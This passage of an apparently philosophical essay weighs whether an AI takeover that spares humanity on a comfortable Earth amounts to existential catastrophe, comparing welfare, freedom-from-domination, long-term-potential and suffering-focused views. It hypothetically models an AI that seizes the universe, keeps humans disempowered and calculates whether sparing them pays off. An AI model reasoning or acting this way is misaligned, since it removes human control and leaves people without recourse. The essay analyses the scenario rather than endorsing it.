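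The verdict also depends on what the AI does with the rest of the universe. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, because he sees no reason to think value is limited to one biological species. If the AI filled the galaxies it controlled with happy, thoughtful beings, humans would still be disempowered, but much of the potential Bostrom cares about might survive. If it made only paperclips, nothing of value would exist outside the human reservation.

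Ord describes one kind of existential catastrophe as an "unrecoverable dystopia", a civilisation locked into a terrible form with little or no value. A comfortable Earth isn't terrible and has a great deal of value, so it fits his general definition of destroyed potential much better than it fits this description. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares definitions based on lost potential with definitions based on lost expected value. If humanity was almost certain to die out anyway, an AI that took over and spared everyone would increase the expected value of the future while ending any chance of a much better one.

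The same uncertainty applies to how people would experience the outcome. In the earlier paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom calls an outcome "terminal" if it kills people or permanently prevents them from living the sort of life they aspire to. His examples for a single person include death and a lifetime prison sentence. Many people would be content to stay in one solar system, but a child who wanted to explore the galaxy might experience it as a large and pleasant prison.

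Bostrom's best argument against the comfortable Earth is that we may be badly wrong about what is valuable, so we should keep the ability to recognise our mistakes and change course. This argument doesn't require counting unborn people. Past societies came to reject things they had once defended, such as slavery. A disempowered humanity could make moral discoveries too, but could act on them only where the AI allowed. If it realised after a thousand years that it should have claimed more of the universe, or stopped something the AI was doing there, it would be too late.

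The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom also quotes, thinks of the human future as a network of shared projects, including building a fairer society, seeking knowledge, continuing artistic traditions and raising grandchildren who have projects of their own. Most of these could go on for a very long time on a comfortable Earth, so the outcome is much further from extinction on this view than by the arithmetic. The view also gives people a reason to object if the AI quietly steers their culture, since the projects would no longer be fully theirs.

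### Counting the suffering

For people who mainly want to prevent suffering, stars with no life around them are not a loss. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines suffering risks as risks of an adverse outcome that would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale. A comfortable Earth is too small to qualify, but it would still contain illness, grief and violence, and possibly hundreds of millions of years of animals starving or being eaten alive.

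How bad this is depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Someone might think an hour of severe suffering outweighs up to a thousand good hours. They would judge the comfortable Earth worse than an empty one if its inhabitants suffered severely for more than about one hour in a thousand. Some people think no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, so they would judge the comfortable Earth better than an empty one only if the AI prevented that suffering completely. The AI could probably do this, but it would have a reason to only if the payer asked for it.

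Such a person might prefer extinction even if every human on Earth wanted to go on living. This view doesn't depend on a factual mistake, though many would take that preference as evidence against it. People who hold it would care far more about what the AI did elsewhere, since anything it ran across billions of galaxies could contain vastly more suffering than the Earth. They would also consider the chance that somebody might later use the survivors as hostages.

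### Where the verdicts part

The four ways of judging the outcome differ most clearly in what they count as an improvement. The table starts from a comfortable Earth ruled by an indifferent AI and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Value of the lives on offer | Freedom from domination | Long-term potential | Prevention of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans get a thousand more stars | Far more good lives | No change | Almost no change | Worse if the new lives include much suffering |
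| The AI keeps the other stars but can no longer interfere on Earth | Little change at first | The AI no longer dominates anyone | Almost no change | Little change at first |
| Nobody on Earth, human or animal, suffers severely | Better | No change | Almost no change | Much better |
| The AI fills its galaxies with happy beings who never suffer | No change for humans | No change | Much better, if "humanity" includes the AI's civilisation | Little change |

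The same gift to humans could therefore be generous by one standard and worthless by another. Someone who simply wanted more people to have good lives would be delighted if humans got a thousand stars, but someone who cared about humans not being dominated would rather they got one planet that the AI could never interfere with.

The standards differ less on the bad cases. Bostrom expects general agreement that it would be a dismal failure if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers went unused. Such a population would have poor lives, no power, little potential and a lot of suffering. This counts strongly against the shelters that use the fewest resources, whatever one thinks of the comfortable Earth.

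People still disagree partly because they compare the outcome with different things. Those who call it close to total loss compare it with a future in which humans keep control of the stars, while those who call it a great relief compare it with death. Sparrow compares it with not building superintelligence at all. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, and asks only that they recognise this as a threat rather than a promise. Someone facing certain extinction could accept everything he says about freedom and still choose to be spared.

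### Why the keeper's motive matters

A pleasant Earth is likely to last longer under an AI that cares slightly about humans than under one that only wants a reward. Nesov argues that even slight care for humans can persist indefinitely if AIs are competent enough to stop their own values from drifting. An AI that cares about humans has a reason to preserve that care, because it would do less for them in future if the care faded. It has no similar reason to preserve its expectation of a reward.

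Small risks add up over a billion years. For humanity to have a 50% chance of lasting that long, the chance that the AI changes its mind must average less than about one in 1.4 billion per year. If a strategic AI reconsidered every century whether anyone would reward it for sparing humanity, it would have to reach the same conclusion ten million times.

This is less fragile than it sounds, because once the AI has expanded, it gains little by taking the Sun. If the reward is one ten-millionth of reachable resources and the AI would otherwise gain one star, it should keep sparing people unless it thinks the chance of being rewarded is below about one in 200 trillion. But the AI would also consider the danger that humans pose. If it saw a one in a trillion chance that they would someday cause it to lose everything, it would spare them only while it thought the chance of reward was above one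 in 100,000. An AI that spares people for a reward therefore has reason to guard them more closely as its doubts about the reward grow.

Some readers expect this balance to fail quickly. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* calls it very fragile, because humans would die out, quickly or slowly, if they were even slightly less valuable to the AI than another use of the same resources, and would get a real share of power if they were slightly more valuable. A commenter on *Quick polls on AGI doom* thinks that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way end up dead. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also considers it unlikely that humans would survive for long after AIs gained control of the future. Someone replied to the poll comment that humans protect many species that are small obstacles to them, but that is evidence of a little kindness, which a purely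 strategic AI lacks.

A binding commitment would remove most of the risk that the AI changes its mind, but people would still have no claim they could enforce. In Pettit's account, a free citizen has legal protection for basic choices and some recourse against anyone who violates that protection. People on a spared Earth might have a form of protection, because the AI would lose its reward by harming them, but they would have no recourse. If the AI moved a million people out of their homes to make room for a telescope, they could complain to the AI, which doesn't care, or hope that the party rewarding it noticed and cared. The AI and that party could also agree to change the terms of their bargain without asking the people it concerned.

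According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the republican remedy for domination is to make a master "less of a master" rather than a better person. Anyone who wanted to apply this advice through incentives would reward the AI for giving up power over humans, for example by letting them keep weapons or build their own AIs. An AI that saw humans as a possible danger would want a much larger reward for that than for keeping them comfortable.

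### A large good, whatever the motive

The strongest reply is that how good a life is depends on what it is like for the person living it. A successful operation does a patient just as much good if the surgeon cares only about the fee. If a child on a spared Earth grows up loved, healthy and interested in things, it is hard to see how the AI's reasons for leaving her alone could make her childhood less good. Billions of such lives would be worth a great deal even if an AI had taken other galaxies, since lives like these seem to be the reason for wanting the galaxies.

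History also gives the reply some support. Ordinary people have some of their present rights because rulers needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers often provided schools and hospitals for selfish reasons, but people still benefited from them. Most people today have almost no influence over the course of civilisation either, and they depend for their safety on governments and armies that could crush them.

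But the people in this history had leverage over their rulers, which the reply takes for granted. Rulers who needed their people had to bargain with them, and people could strike, rebel or vote. On a spared Earth, the AI needs humans only because a third party will give it something for sparing them, and humans can't withhold anything from it. Their lives could be as good as any today for as long as the arrangement lasted. Their security would depend on the third party, or on a rule that the AI could no longer break.
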